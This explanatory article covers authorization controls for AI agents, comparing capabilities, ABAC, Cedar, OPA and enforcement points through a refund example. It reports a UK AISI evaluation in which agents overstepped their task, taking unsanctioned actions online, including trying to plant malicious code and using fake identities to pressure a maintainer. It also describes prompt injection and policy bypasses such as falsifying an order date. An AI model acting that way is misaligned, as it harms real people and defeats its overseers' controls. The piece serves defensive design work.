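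Hardy's experience at Tymshare shows the risk of trying to solve the problem with more rules. Each time Tymshare allowed programs to open files in a new situation, it created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Action-level authorization also puts rules on top of broad authority, so it may become complicated in the same way.

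Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify an object and grant permission to use it. Under this design, a user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file can't direct output to it, even if they know its name. In the refund example, the payment system could give the agent a reference to the card used to pay for the order, and the refund tool could accept only such references.

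Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this approach all the way from the user to the tool. They note that a capability covering an entire email service would still give an agent too much authority. Someone therefore has to decide how to limit each capability to the action it authorizes.

### The UK evaluation

An agent can also misuse broad authority without an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes such a case in its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

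In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure one of its maintainers. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident.

No agent escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment that separated the test from the institute's other systems. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools for the task. It had also turned off the model developers' misuse filters, as it routinely did to measure what the models could do. The internet access also allowed an agent to contact strangers, much as permission to create refunds covers both request A and request B.

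In the opinion article *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task. In a containment failure, by contrast, the agent defeats security controls to gain more access. A stronger sandbox is a remedy for containment failures, but it would not have prevented actions that used the internet access AISI had provided.

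The numbers are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Mistakes in the setup led some agents to believe, wrongly, that they had to go beyond the challenge's intended scope to solve it, though others behaved this way even with the instructions they needed. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people over the internet. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behavior is in other circumstances, and it is still investigating how far the agent believed the situation was fictional.

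The evaluation had no action-level authorization, so the incident also did not test that kind of control. General security monitoring detected the activity only after it had begun. AISI is now introducing finer network access controls and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Rules for these will be harder to write than the refund rule, which compares a card number with a record, because an agent solving an open-ended challenge may have legitimate reasons to contact many different sites.

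### Is this only ABAC under a new name?

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can already express the refund rule by treating the destination as an attribute of the refund. This supports the objection that action-level authorization is merely ABAC under a new name. Proponents of action-level authorization concede much of this. Surapani and colleagues write that "no individual principle here is new", and Zhu and Wang accept that existing methods can enforce limits based on a user's request once someone has put those limits in a form the system can use.

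The idea of tying permissions to a task is also decades old. Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, criticized access control that considers only whether a subject has a permission, because the subject can then use the permission any number of times and for any purpose. If *S* is the set of subjects, *O* the set of objects and *A* the set of actions, they write the classical set of permissions as

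*P* ⊆ *S* × *O* × *A*

and replace it with

*P* ⊆ *S* × *O* × *A* × *U* × *AS*

Here *U* specifies how many times and for how long a permission can be used, and *AS* is the set of authorization steps, each the electronic equivalent of signing a form. One member of an authorized group grants a step, which activates certain permissions for a particular task. Each use of a permission reduces a count, and the permission becomes unavailable when the count reaches its limit. The system can also put a step on hold without canceling it.

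If a supervisor approved the refund for order 2075, such a system could activate permission for one refund. After the agent had used it, a second attempt would fail. Thomas and Sandhu named "agent-based distributed computing" as a use for their model, although the software agents of 1997 were not language models.

Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, proposed a broader framework called usage control. Its decisions can depend on authorizations, which concern the attributes of the subject and object; obligations, which are things someone must do; and conditions, which are facts about the environment. The system can check these before or during an action, and the action can change the attributes on which later decisions depend. In one example, buying an e-book reduces the buyer's account balance.

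For the refund agent, an obligation might require an employee to confirm that the returned goods have arrived, and a condition might require the fraud-detection service to be running. Request A would reduce the amount still refundable on the order from $120 to zero, so an identical second request would fail. Usage control therefore already provided much of what action-level authorization does, including making decisions that depend on earlier actions.

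Agents differ mainly in the inputs that these decisions need. Thomas and Sandhu designed their model for workflows in which human-written application logic controlled when each authorization took effect. With an AI agent, the decision may instead depend on what the user asked for, who passed authority to the agent and whether an argument came from an untrusted email. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the surrounding software cannot supply these facts reliably, an ABAC system will either deny too much or rely on attributes "produced by the very model it governs". For example, an agent that has followed a malicious email might describe request B as ordinary customer service.

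Zhu and Wang propose deriving these inputs from the user's own message. Their system turns the message into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted operations and limits, then checks each proposed call against it. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50 dated yesterday, the system rejects a call to create an entry of 2350 or one with a different date. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the model's earlier answers cannot add permissions. The software can still misinterpret the message, and Zhu and Wang identify the certificates' precision as the main remaining bottleneck.

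Enforcement also changes. In a conventional refund application, programmers could put the destination rule in the one procedure that issued refunds. An agent may use tools from many suppliers, so a company needs a way to intercept calls to all of them and describe each call in the terms its rules use. Zhu and Wang note that the June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol did not cover authorizing the intended effect of each request.

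The objection is correct about the form of the rules, which an ABAC policy engine could evaluate. But it is incomplete, because action-level authorization also requires obtaining trustworthy facts about a user's request and intercepting calls that a language model has chosen. A company with an existing ABAC system may be able to keep its policy engine, but it will still have to build these other parts.

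### Roles as an upper bound

Kuhn and colleagues' approach, in which roles set the maximum permissions, also suits an agent whose permissions change with each task. Zhu and Wang state the principle formally:

*P*_session(*u*) ⪯ *P*_static(*a*)

The left side is what the agent may do after the user makes request *u*. The right side is what the organization has permanently allowed for application *a*, and the symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive than". A user's request can remove permissions but never add them. If the system misunderstands a request, the agent may get more authority than the user intended, but not more than the organization allows.

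Del Rosario and colleagues show how developers can limit an agent's tools for a particular task in CrewAI, a framework for building groups of agents. A developer can give a financial agent one tool for looking up market data and another for making trades. For a research task, the developer lists only the first tool, and this list overrides the agent's full set. If the developer does not define a list for the task, the agent gets all its tools, including the one for making trades.

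In 2025, Del Rosario and colleagues proposed adding role-based limits to CrewAI, which had none of this kind at the time. A planner would label each task with a role, such as DataReader, and the system would refuse any tool outside that role even if the plan included it. One weakness is that the planner is a language model, so if it can choose any role, a manipulated plan may include a more powerful one. The role is a dependable limit only if something outside the model restricts which roles the planner can assign.

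Suppose the Support role allows the support agent to read orders, send emails and create refunds, but not to change payroll records. When a customer asks where a package is, the agent needs only the tool for reading orders. If it has only that tool, a prompt injection in the order notes cannot produce a refund. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent needs the refund tool, so only the rule about the destination can separate request A from request B.

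Surapani and colleagues also recommend combining roles for broad permissions, attributes for the circumstances of each call, capabilities for authority that one agent passes to another, and controls on where sensitive data may go. They acknowledge that it is hard to combine so many methods without producing policies that nobody can understand or delays that users will not accept.

A task grant is the part of a user's authority that an agent receives for one task, under stated limits. Zhou and Zhang distinguish it from an approval, in which the user or a designated reviewer confirms a sensitive action or expands the grant. If an agent looking into a late package finds that the customer is owed a refund, it can ask for an approval but cannot expand its own grant.

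A system can also lose a grant's limits before the request reaches the tool. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues an access token that carries only a broad permission, the "send mail" scope. The token is valid, so the mail service would deliver the summary even if the agent addressed it to Bob. To prevent this, either the mail service must receive the limits on content and recipient along with the token, or another component must enforce them before the request arrives.

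## How does a policy engine decide one action?

The refund rule allows refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and only up to the amount the customer paid. To apply it, a system must turn the agent's tool call into a request that a policy engine can evaluate, then carry out exactly the action the engine approved.

For request A, the $120 refund on order 2075 to the original card, the whole sequence has eight steps:

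1. The enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the refund tool.
2. Software puts the call in a standard form, so that "$120.00" and "120 USD" become the same value.
3. It resolves the resource by finding the actual order and card. A phrase such as "card on file" has to become one specific card.
4. It gathers context, such as the employee the agent works for, what the customer paid and whether there is a fraud alert.
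5. The policy engine evaluates the rules.
6. The engine returns allow, deny or ask. "Ask" sends the request to a person.
7. If the answer is allow, the enforcement point executes exactly the request that the engine judged.
8. The system records the request, the facts, the version of the rules and the decision.

Products divide these steps among their components differently. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a client that developers add to an existing agent with about ten lines of code. The client intercepts each call and sends it, with its context, to a central server. The server's rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments, the target address and earlier calls in the session. The server can also consult a language model or a person. The agent's side supplies its own identity, role and trust level, so the server's decision is only as reliable as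 that information. The paper reports no measurements of how well the system works.

### The decision as a function

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, present a runtime, the software that runs an agent and its tools, and define its decision as a mathematical function. With the set of possible arguments written as *Args*, the function is:

*D* : *T* × *Args* × Σ × *P* → {allow, prompt, deny}

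*T* is the set of tools, Σ is the state of the running system, and *P* is the policy. "Prompt" means the system asks for confirmation. Without *Args*, the function would return the same answer for request A and request B, because both call the same tool in the same state under the same policy.

Each rule in Agentao tests the tool's name, the arguments and the state, and applies only if all three tests succeed. The runtime follows a fixed order, starting with built-in safety checks that can only deny. If the agent is in read-only mode, the runtime then denies any tool that can change something. It then checks the deny rules for the current run, the rules of the host application (the program in which the agent runs) and the rules of the agent's current mode, in that order.

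The policy engine applies the first of the host's rules that matches the action, so their order matters. If a rule that allows all refunds comes before one that denies refunds to new accounts, the second rule has no effect.

When no rule matches a call, the runtime asks for confirmation if the tool's developer marked the tool as requiring confirmation, and otherwise allows the call. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative, and it does reject malformed calls and unknown tools. But outside read-only mode, a newly added refund tool could send money to anyone without confirmation if its developer forgot to mark it and nobody had written a rule for it.

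### The refund rule in Cedar

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has the opposite default. According to Cedar's documentation, its engine denies any request that no policy permits. A request has four parts: a principal, an action, a resource and a context, which is a record of other facts. In this example the principal is the employee whose authority the agent uses. The refund rule could look like this:

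```
permit (
  principal in Role::"Support",
  action == Action::"CreateRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.destination == resource.originalCard &&
  context.amount <= resource.amountPaid
};
```

The part in parentheses works like an ordinary RBAC permission. The `when` clause adds checks on the arguments. The destination and amount come from the agent's call, and the original card and the amount paid come from the company's payment records. Cedar does not fetch these records, so the application has to supply them.

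A second policy stops all refunds while there is a fraud alert:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"CreateRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.fraudAlert };
```

Each policy evaluates to true, false or error. For a request *q*, the engine combines the results as follows:

Allow(*q*) ⇔ some permit policy is true for *q*, and no forbid policy is true for *q*

| Request | Permit policy | Forbid policy | Decision |
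|---|---|---|---|
| A, no fraud alert | True | False | Allow |
| B, no fraud alert | False, because the destination is not the original card | False | Deny, because nothing permits it |
| A, during a fraud alert | True | True | Deny, because forbid overrides permit |
| A, with the alert status missing | True | Error | Allow |

The order of the policies makes no difference, unlike in Agentao. An administrator can read the fraud policy by itself and know that no current or future permit policy will override it.

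However, a single permit is enough to allow a request. Suppose a colleague adds a policy that lets the Support role issue any refund under $500. Cedar would then allow Request B because it satisfies the new policy, even though it doesn't satisfy the original one. If the company wants the destination limit to apply regardless of which permits are added later, it must also write that limit as a forbid policy.

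### When a policy fails with an error

The last row of the table shows a weakness of forbid policies. Suppose the fraud-detection service is down and the application leaves `fraudAlert` out of the request. The forbid policy then produces an error because it refers to a missing attribute, and Cedar skips any policy that produces an error. Only the permit policy remains, so Cedar allows the refund.

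If the payment records do not supply `originalCard`, an attribute the permit policy needs, Cedar skips that policy and denies the refund. Errors in permit policies therefore fail closed, meaning the system refuses the action, while errors in forbid policies can fail open and allow it.

The blog One Cloud Please gives the example of a forbid policy that depends on whether a call comes from an administrators' network. For calls from elsewhere, the application omits this value instead of setting it to false. The policy then fails with an error, and Cedar allows the call.

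Cedar's designers decided against denying every request that triggers an error, because an application that works well with 100 policies might suddenly refuse everything if the 101st contained a mistake. Cedar still reports the error alongside its decision, so an application can choose to refuse the request anyway. Refusing is probably the better choice for payments, where a delayed refund usually costs less than a fraudulent one.

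The company can also rewrite the policy so that a missing fact blocks the refund:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"CreateRefund",
  resource
)
unless { context has fraudAlert && !context.fraudAlert };
```

This version forbids refunds unless the application explicitly reports that there is no alert. Cedar's validator helps find such problems by comparing policies with a schema, which describes the attributes each request should contain. It flags any policy that uses an optional attribute without first checking that the attribute exists. Policies that pass do not cause these errors at run time, as long as the requests and stored data also follow the schema.

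### Amazon's AgentCore Policy

AWS uses Cedar in a product for controlling agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway between agents and their tools that intercepts each call passing through it and checks the call against the customer's policies. AWS announced the product's general availability in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*).

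AWS's *Policy Overview* uses an example to show how the gateway turns a refund call into a Cedar request. The call is for a $450 refund on order 12345 and includes a login token for the user "refund-agent". The gateway takes the principal from the token and the action from the tool's name, copies the arguments into the context, and sets itself as the resource. A sample policy permits this user to issue refunds under $500, so Cedar returns allow.

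Before enforcing the policies, customers can run them in a mode that only logs decisions. The gateway also hides tools from the model if the policies would always deny them.

AgentCore's policies cannot express the refund rule the way the Cedar example above does. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the resource must be the gateway, and policy writers cannot add new resource types, such as orders. A policy can therefore read the destination the agent supplied but cannot look up the card used to pay for order 2075.

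The reliability of each fact also depends on its source. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a discount policy that combines a customer's tier from the login token with the order quantity from the tool call. The tier is more reliable because the model writes the tool call but cannot alter the token.

Checking a value that the model wrote works well if the value determines what the tool does. An agent gains nothing by understating a refund if the tool pays only the stated amount. The check works badly if the value only describes something, such as when an order was placed. One of AWS's sample policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order, but it reads the order date from the tool's input. An agent could get past the policy by entering a more recent date, unless the refund tool compared the date with the company's records.

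AWS has since released a possible way around the missing order data. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls and their results. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if it received approval for the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. A company could similarly permit a refund only if an earlier order lookup in the session returned the same card. The card number would then come from the lookup tool instead of the model, but the agent would have to look up the order before every refund.

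### What the proofs cover

Cedar's developers modeled the language in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, and proved several of its properties. AWS lists three results about how the engine combines policies: it denies by default, forbid overrides permit, and the order of the policies does not affect the decision. The developers also proved that the validator's algorithm is correct.

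These proofs apply to the Lean model. Customers run a separate engine written in the Rust programming language. The developers compare the two with automated tests, which provide good evidence that the engine behaves like the model but do not prove it for every input.

Cedar has no loops, and its policies cannot change stored data, so software can also translate a company's own policies into formulas and analyze them. AWS's analysis tool can find a policy that never permits anything because it requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, an author adds a condition to an exception that blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products. The condition narrows the exception, so an order of 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for a discount. The tool reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the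 change looks stricter.

AWS writes that organizations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". The proofs establish what a policy permits, but not whether that is what its author intended. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy it gives tests whether the amount is less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 is denied. A check for contradictions would not find this mistake, because the policy does not contradict itself.

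The same policy identifies the permitted user by the username "John". Cedar's documentation warns against this because a new employee given a former employee's username could inherit that person's permissions. It recommends permanent identifiers that are never reassigned.

The proofs also assume that the facts in a request are true. If the payment records list the wrong card for order 2075, Cedar will evaluate the policy correctly and approve a payment to the wrong card.

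### Open Policy Agent and relationship-based engines

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine with its own language, Rego. Cedar fixes the parts of a request and returns only allow or deny. OPA accepts any structured data and can return any structured data, so a company can have it answer "ask" or give a list of reasons. In Rego, the refund rule could look like this:

```
default allow := false

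allow if {
  "Support" in input.roles
  input.action == "create_refund"
  input.destination == data.orders[input.order].card
  input.amount <= data.orders[input.order].paid
}
```

Here `input` is the request and `data` holds facts that the company has loaded into the engine. Every line inside the braces must be true. The policy author has to write the default denial on the first line, whereas Cedar denies by default. If some rules allow and others deny, the author must also write down which takes priority. Missing facts cause much the same problem as in Cedar, because a deny rule that refers to a missing field does not apply.

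OPA is flexible, so each product has to define what its requests contain. Affinidi's *OPA policy input reference* documents one layout for policies on its gateway and another for policies on MCP tools. A rule copied from one kind of policy to the other may refer to fields that do not exist there.

Oracle has built a prototype that uses OPA as the second of two checks on an agent. In Oracle's example, a user with permission to read and delete files asks for this month's sales report. The first check compares each action with that request, so it blocks the agent from deleting the report. If the agent tries to read another team's private report, the action may pass the first check because the user asked to read a report. OPA then applies the company's policy and blocks the action.

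Relationship-based engines instead store relationships between people, groups and objects, and grant access by following them. The best known is Zanzibar, which handles permissions for services such as Google Drive and YouTube. Google's engineers described it in 2019. If an employee belongs to a team and that team can view a folder, the employee can view the documents in the folder.

Such an engine could determine that an employee is responsible for order 2075. The company would still need another rule for the amount and destination of a refund, because those are not relationships. Some later engines modeled on Zanzibar, however, let policy writers attach conditions to a relationship.

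### Can equivalent actions share one form?

All these engines depend on the description of the action they receive. If a policy forbids deployments to "production" and the agent's call uses "prod", the policy will not match unless something converts one name to the other. Cedar leaves this to the application, and its documentation recommends normalizing data before requesting a decision.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, makes this step central to an authorization system for agents. Faramesh converts each proposal *i* into a standard or "canonical" form *c* and then computes a hash *h*, a short fingerprint that in practice differs for any two different forms:

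*c* = Canon(*i*), *h* = *H*(*c*)

In Fatmi's example, an agent might ask in plain English to deploy the payments service to production, call a "deploy" tool with the environment "prod", or call a "release" tool with the environment "production". All three requests become the same form, with the same hash. Policies and logs use only this form.

An engine that applies fixed rules to the agent's original text is deterministic, because it always gives the same answer for the same text. Fatmi's argument that authorization cannot be deterministic without a canonical form is therefore too strong. But without one, the engine cannot guarantee the same answer for two descriptions of the same action. The canonical form is meant to provide that guarantee, so it must be the same for all actions that have the same effects.

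In Fatmi's test, 10,000 trials produced a single hash. The variations included different field orders, alternative names such as "prod", other data formats and tool layouts, and default values that were either explicit or left out. Shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, were one of the eight kinds of action in the workload, but the variations did not include different commands with the same effect. That is the harder case. These three commands all normally delete a directory named "build" and everything in it:

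```
rm -r build
find build -delete
python3 -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('build')"
```

A policy engine cannot tell that these commands are equivalent by reordering fields or replacing synonyms. A fourth command, `sh cleanup.sh`, might do the same thing, depending on what the file contains when the command runs. Even `rm -r build` deletes different files depending on which directory the agent runs it in.

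A perfect canonical form would let a computer determine whether any two commands have the same effect by comparing their forms. No algorithm can produce such a form for unrestricted shell commands, because they can run arbitrary programs, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way. Fatmi's requirement is therefore impossible to meet for unrestricted shell commands, though it is realistic for a refund tool with a few well-defined fields.

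Default denial makes an imperfect canonical form much safer. If equivalent commands have different forms, a policy that forbids `rm -r build` will miss the other two, but a policy that permits only a short list of exact commands will at worst block a harmless one.

The opposite mistake, giving different actions the same form, is dangerous for permit policies because approving one action then approves another. In one of Fatmi's examples, the software removes a trailing space from an email's text. That is harmless in an email, but two file names can differ only by a trailing space.

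Agentao treats the shell as a special risk. In the mode that lets an agent edit project files, it typically asks for confirmation before broad shell commands and denies destructive ones. But recognizing a destructive command raises the same difficulty. A company can avoid much of it by giving the agent a narrow tool that deletes one named directory, or by running commands in a sandbox where they can do little damage.

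### From approval to execution

After the engine approves a request, the agent must not be able to change it. In Faramesh, an approval is a signed permit that contains the hash of the action and an expiry time, and identifies the policy version and system state the engine used to decide. The tool must refuse any call without a matching permit. If the agent gets a permit for request A and then changes the destination to the bank account in request B, the hash no longer matches and the tool refuses to pay.

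Fatmi tested this with 10,000 direct calls to tools, 10,000 calls through alternative software and 10,000 attempts to reuse a permit for a different action. None succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.93 percent coverage that Fatmi reports in normal operation. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempted executions that did not go ahead without a valid permit, so about 7 in 10,000 went ahead without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test software introduced deliberately. The tests also used tools that Fatmi had equipped to check permits, and an ordinary tool would not check them.

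The hash fixes the request, but the facts behind the decision can still change before the tool runs. A short expiry time reduces this risk, and checking again at the last possible moment, as Santos-Grueiro proposes, reduces it further.

Agents can also create the problem by proposing several calls at once. In the procedure that Jin and colleagues published, Agentao decides on all the calls in a model response before it runs any of them, and updates its state only afterward. If the response contained request A twice, a rule that checked the refundable amount in this state would read $120 both times and allow both refunds.

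InfoQ describes a similar case from AWS's Dogwood announcement. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time, under a limit of $5,000. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet. A policy that adds up requested transfers denies the third.

Faramesh catches exact duplicates by executing each hash only once unless a policy allows repeats. When Fatmi sent a million copies of one request through 64 parallel processes, the request never ran twice. This would stop a second copy of request A, but not a second refund of $119, which has a different hash. It could also block a legitimate refund if a customer returned two $60 items from order 2075 on different days, because the two requests might be identical. To tell them apart, the company would have to include something like a return number in the canonical form.

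Asking a person for approval adds time between the request and its execution. Engines that return only allow or deny also need a way to indicate that approval is required. Cerbos, which sells a policy engine, recommends in *Not every authorization decision is allow or deny* that the engine return a denial with a requirement attached, such as a manager's approval for a refund above $500. The requirement does not change the denial.

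When a person approves an action, Faramesh adds the approval to the system's state as a new fact and evaluates the request again, whereas Agentao puts the confirmed call straight onto the list of calls to run. If a fraud alert arrives while a manager is considering a refund, Faramesh can take the alert into account in its second evaluation, but Agentao does not evaluate the call again.

### How long a decision takes

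NIST worried that judging every request in real time might be too burdensome but gave no figures. Fatmi measured decision times on an Apple M1 workstation with 256 policies and 64 kilobytes of state. The median was 2.24 milliseconds, and 95 percent of decisions took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. These times cover putting the action in canonical form, evaluating the policies and recording the decision. Evaluation was the slowest part, with a median of 0.94 milliseconds.

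A language model usually takes far longer than this to write a tool call, so the policy engine itself is unlikely to slow an agent noticeably. But Fatmi ran everything on one machine, with the facts already available. Fetching payment records from another server before each refund would add time, and the measurements do not show how the system would perform across a large organization.

### Recording the decision

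For each decision, Faramesh records a sequence number, the time, the outcome, the policy version, and hashes of the action and the system's state. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one, so anyone who later altered or removed a record would break the chain of hashes, and an auditor could detect the change.

The records let a company test new rules on old requests. Before lowering its refund limit, it could run last month's refunds through the new policy and count how many it would deny, without paying or refusing anyone. Fatmi writes that this needs no data beyond the record itself, but nobody can recover an order number or an amount from a hash, so the company also has to keep the original actions, the facts and the old policies, some of which may be sensitive.

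Faramesh's log contains only decisions, so an auditor can see that the engine allowed a $120 refund but not whether the customer received the money. For every call it runs, Agentao records the decision, the start of the call, and its completion or failure, in that order. An auditor who finds a start without an earlier decision knows that the call bypassed the policy engine.

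## Where is the check placed, and which actions never reach it?

A policy engine can evaluate only the requests that an enforcement point sends it, so complete mediation fails if the refund agent can also make request B from a script that bypasses that point. The location of the enforcement point therefore determines which actions a company can control and which facts its rules can use.

### Five places for a check

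*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes four common places for a check: a wrapper in the agent's code, a gateway in front of an MCP server, a proxy on the network and a hook in a coding agent. The check can also be placed in the service that owns the resource, such as the payment system.

A wrapper surrounds each tool function inside the agent's own program. It receives the tool's definition and every argument in its original form, so it can distinguish request A from request B. It can't monitor what the function then does on the network, so a function for looking up exchange rates could also send the order history to an outside server. Calls to any tool that a developer forgot to wrap also bypass the check, and a company can add wrappers only if it controls the agent's code.

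An MCP gateway sits between the agent and a server that offers tools, and reads the name and arguments of each call to that server. It can't check calls to tools that the agent reaches some other way, such as a built-in command line, or what the server does after receiving a call. A remote MCP server has its own access to other systems and its own network connections, as Silverlock points out in the Cloudflare paper *The Agent Access Model*.

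A network proxy handles the agent's outgoing web traffic, so it suits agents whose code the company does not control. It also covers programs that the agent starts, as long as their traffic has to pass through it. The proxy can read the destination of each request, and it may also read the arguments if it can decrypt the message and knows the format. Otherwise, it cannot distinguish between requests to the same destination. Purely local actions, such as deleting a file on the agent's own computer, never reach the proxy.

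Coding agents, which write and run software, often let users attach a hook, a script that runs before each tool call. According to *Hooks*, Docker's documentation for one such product, a hook can change a tool's inputs, block a dangerous operation or approve a call without asking the user. The hook receives the tool name and input that the agent reports. For a shell command, the input is just the command's text. If the hook allows `sh cleanup.sh`, every command in `cleanup.sh` runs without another check.

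The payment service receives every refund request, whether from an agent, an employee or a script. It also has the record of the original card, so it is the best place for the refund rule and the hardest to bypass. But the service usually receives only the request and a credential, so it can't check what the user asked the agent to do or whether an instruction in an email prompted the refund. The company may also be unable to add rules to a service that another company runs.

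Silverlock recommends placing checks in both the network and the harness, the software that runs the agent's tools. The harness can distinguish reading from updating, while the network can stop connections that never pass through the harness. A bug in one check does not disable the other. Cloudflare sells network security, so it has an interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound because careful checks on tool calls achieve little if the agent can open any connection to the internet.

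Silverlock does not count the prompt as an enforcement point. An instruction such as "never send data to third parties" influences the model, but text the model reads later can override the instruction.

A company can also identify which actions its controls miss. Shaw cites guardscope, a tool that predicts which of 15 paths a control can check. The tool then uses records from the operating system's kernel to classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented.

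### One policy at four places

A company may use several of these places at once and expect its policy to mean the same thing at each. Shaw tested this on Oathpost, a system Shaw built. Its wrapper, MCP gateway, network proxy and hook all send their requests to one decision point. In one example, a research assistant may search company filings but may not ask for more than 100 results at a time.

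The main test used 1,540 cases. Of these, 180 came with the system, and Shaw generated the other 1,360 by varying inputs that software often handles inconsistently. They included very large numbers, unusual characters and different spellings of the same network address. The wrapper served as the baseline. If *E*ₘ is the set of cases that place *m* can carry, and outₘ(*c*) is the outcome of case *c* there, the requirement was:

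outₘ(*c*) = out_wrapper(*c*) for every *c* ∈ *E*ₘ

An outcome included the decision, the policy version, the result of every rule and any changes to the arguments. Shaw also checked that each call left exactly one matching record in the audit log.

The test made 1,865 comparisons in each of three runs and found no differences. This is good evidence that the gateway, proxy and hook correctly translated the requests they could carry. But one decision point answered every request, which makes the agreement less surprising and means it doesn't show that products with separate decision points would agree. NIST's laboratory builds often had several decision points that did not share information.

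### Fail-open and fail-closed

The one defect appeared in five generated cases with very large integers. The hook did not send these calls to the decision point. The wrapper, gateway and proxy did, and the decision point denied them.

Before sending a request, the hook measured its size with a software package that cannot write out very large integers. The request contained such integers, so the package failed, and the hook handled the error as if the input were too long and stopped without sending the request. The hook was written on the assumption that the decision point would also refuse the input, but the decision point could handle integers of that size. The policy and the policy engine were correct but had no effect on the call, because the request never reached them.

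The result then depended on the fail mode, which sets what the hook does when no decision is available. In a fail-closed session, the hook refused the call. This was safe, but the hook gave the wrong reason and left no record of a decision. It would also have refused a harmless call that contained a large number.

In a fail-open session, the hook returned no verdict and only added one to a count of missing records. The call would then go to the coding agent's own permission system, which might or might not stop it. Shaw tested the hook without a real coding agent, so the study does not show how often such a call would run.

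Oathpost is fail-open by default, even for roles whose rules the operator has chosen to enforce. An operator who sees the policy block ordinary calls could therefore wrongly conclude that nothing gets through without a decision. Shaw recommends the fail-closed setting for every role with enforced rules.

Failing closed means that an outage of the decision point stops the agent's work. Failing open makes more sense while a company is testing a policy and only recording the resulting decisions, since the actions would go ahead anyway.

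### Rules that never apply

The 1,865 comparisons cover only the cases that each place could carry. The gateway and hook could not carry more than three quarters of them:

| Place | Cases compared with the wrapper | Cases not carried | Due to the component itself | Due to the test setup | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39.5 ms |
| Hook | 347 | 1,188 (77%) | 331 | 857 | 43.9 ms |
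| Network proxy | 1,173 | 367 (24%) | 367 | 0 | 54.7 ms |
| MCP gateway | 345 | 1,195 (78%) | 317 | 878 | 91.8 ms |

The hook's row omits the five cases that produced no decision.

Much of the gap came from the test setup. Shaw's test software did not configure the gateway with rules about network destinations, although the gateway supports them. It also presented every tool to the hook as an MCP tool, so the hook could not read file paths and web addresses as it can from the coding agent's own tools. Without these cases, the three places each fail to carry a similar share, 21 to 24 percent of the total. Shaw separated out these cases by reading the code, so a test with a different setup might change the division.

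The remaining limits come from the components. None of the three passes on a credential's expiry time, and each uses an authentication method the operator fixes in advance. An ordinary web request also has no field for the chain of people and agents who delegated authority. A rule that depends on any of this information may work in the wrapper but not at the proxy.

When a request lacks a destination, Oathpost marks a rule about permitted destinations as "not applicable" and allows the call if no other rule fails. Suppose a company lets its agent contact only two outside services and enforces this at an MCP gateway without destination settings. The agent can then use the gateway's tools to contact anyone, despite the rule. Cedar has a similar weakness, since it skips a forbid policy that refers to a missing fact. Shaw advises operators to check that every rule they rely on can take effect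 at each place where they enforce the policy.

### Errors that leave the decision unchanged

Shaw also introduced faults to check whether the tests would detect them. The tests flagged all 2,660 combinations of case and fault in which the fault could make a difference. In 217 of these, the component dropped the arguments before requesting a decision. The decision or its reasons changed in only 120 of those. The tests detected the other 97 by comparing the request that the decision point received with the original call.

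A gateway that lost the destination of every refund would cause no trouble while the company's only rule was a cap on the amount. If the company later required refunds to go to the original card, the gateway could not apply that rule correctly. Comparing decisions alone would not have revealed the fault before the rule was added.

The faults came from the system's own test catalogue, so a perfect score means the tests catch what their author designed them to catch. The tests missed 73 of 149 small changes to the source code of the gateway, proxy and hook, although some of those 73 had no effect on behavior.

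Oathpost evaluates each request with two engines, one written in Python and the other using Open Policy Agent, and gives no decision if they disagree about which rules failed. Of the 343 changes to engine code that would load, 66 percent made the engines disagree on at least one case, and 25 percent were not detected in any case. Comparing the engines cannot expose an error in code they share. Five such errors were found only because a person had written down the correct answers in advance.

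### The cost of each place

Median times ranged from 39.5 milliseconds for the wrapper to 91.8 for the MCP gateway. These times include calling the decision point, running both engines and writing the audit record to a database. At the gateway and proxy, denied calls took nearly as long as allowed ones, even though neither component forwards a denied call. Most of the added time therefore came from the components rather than the tools behind them.

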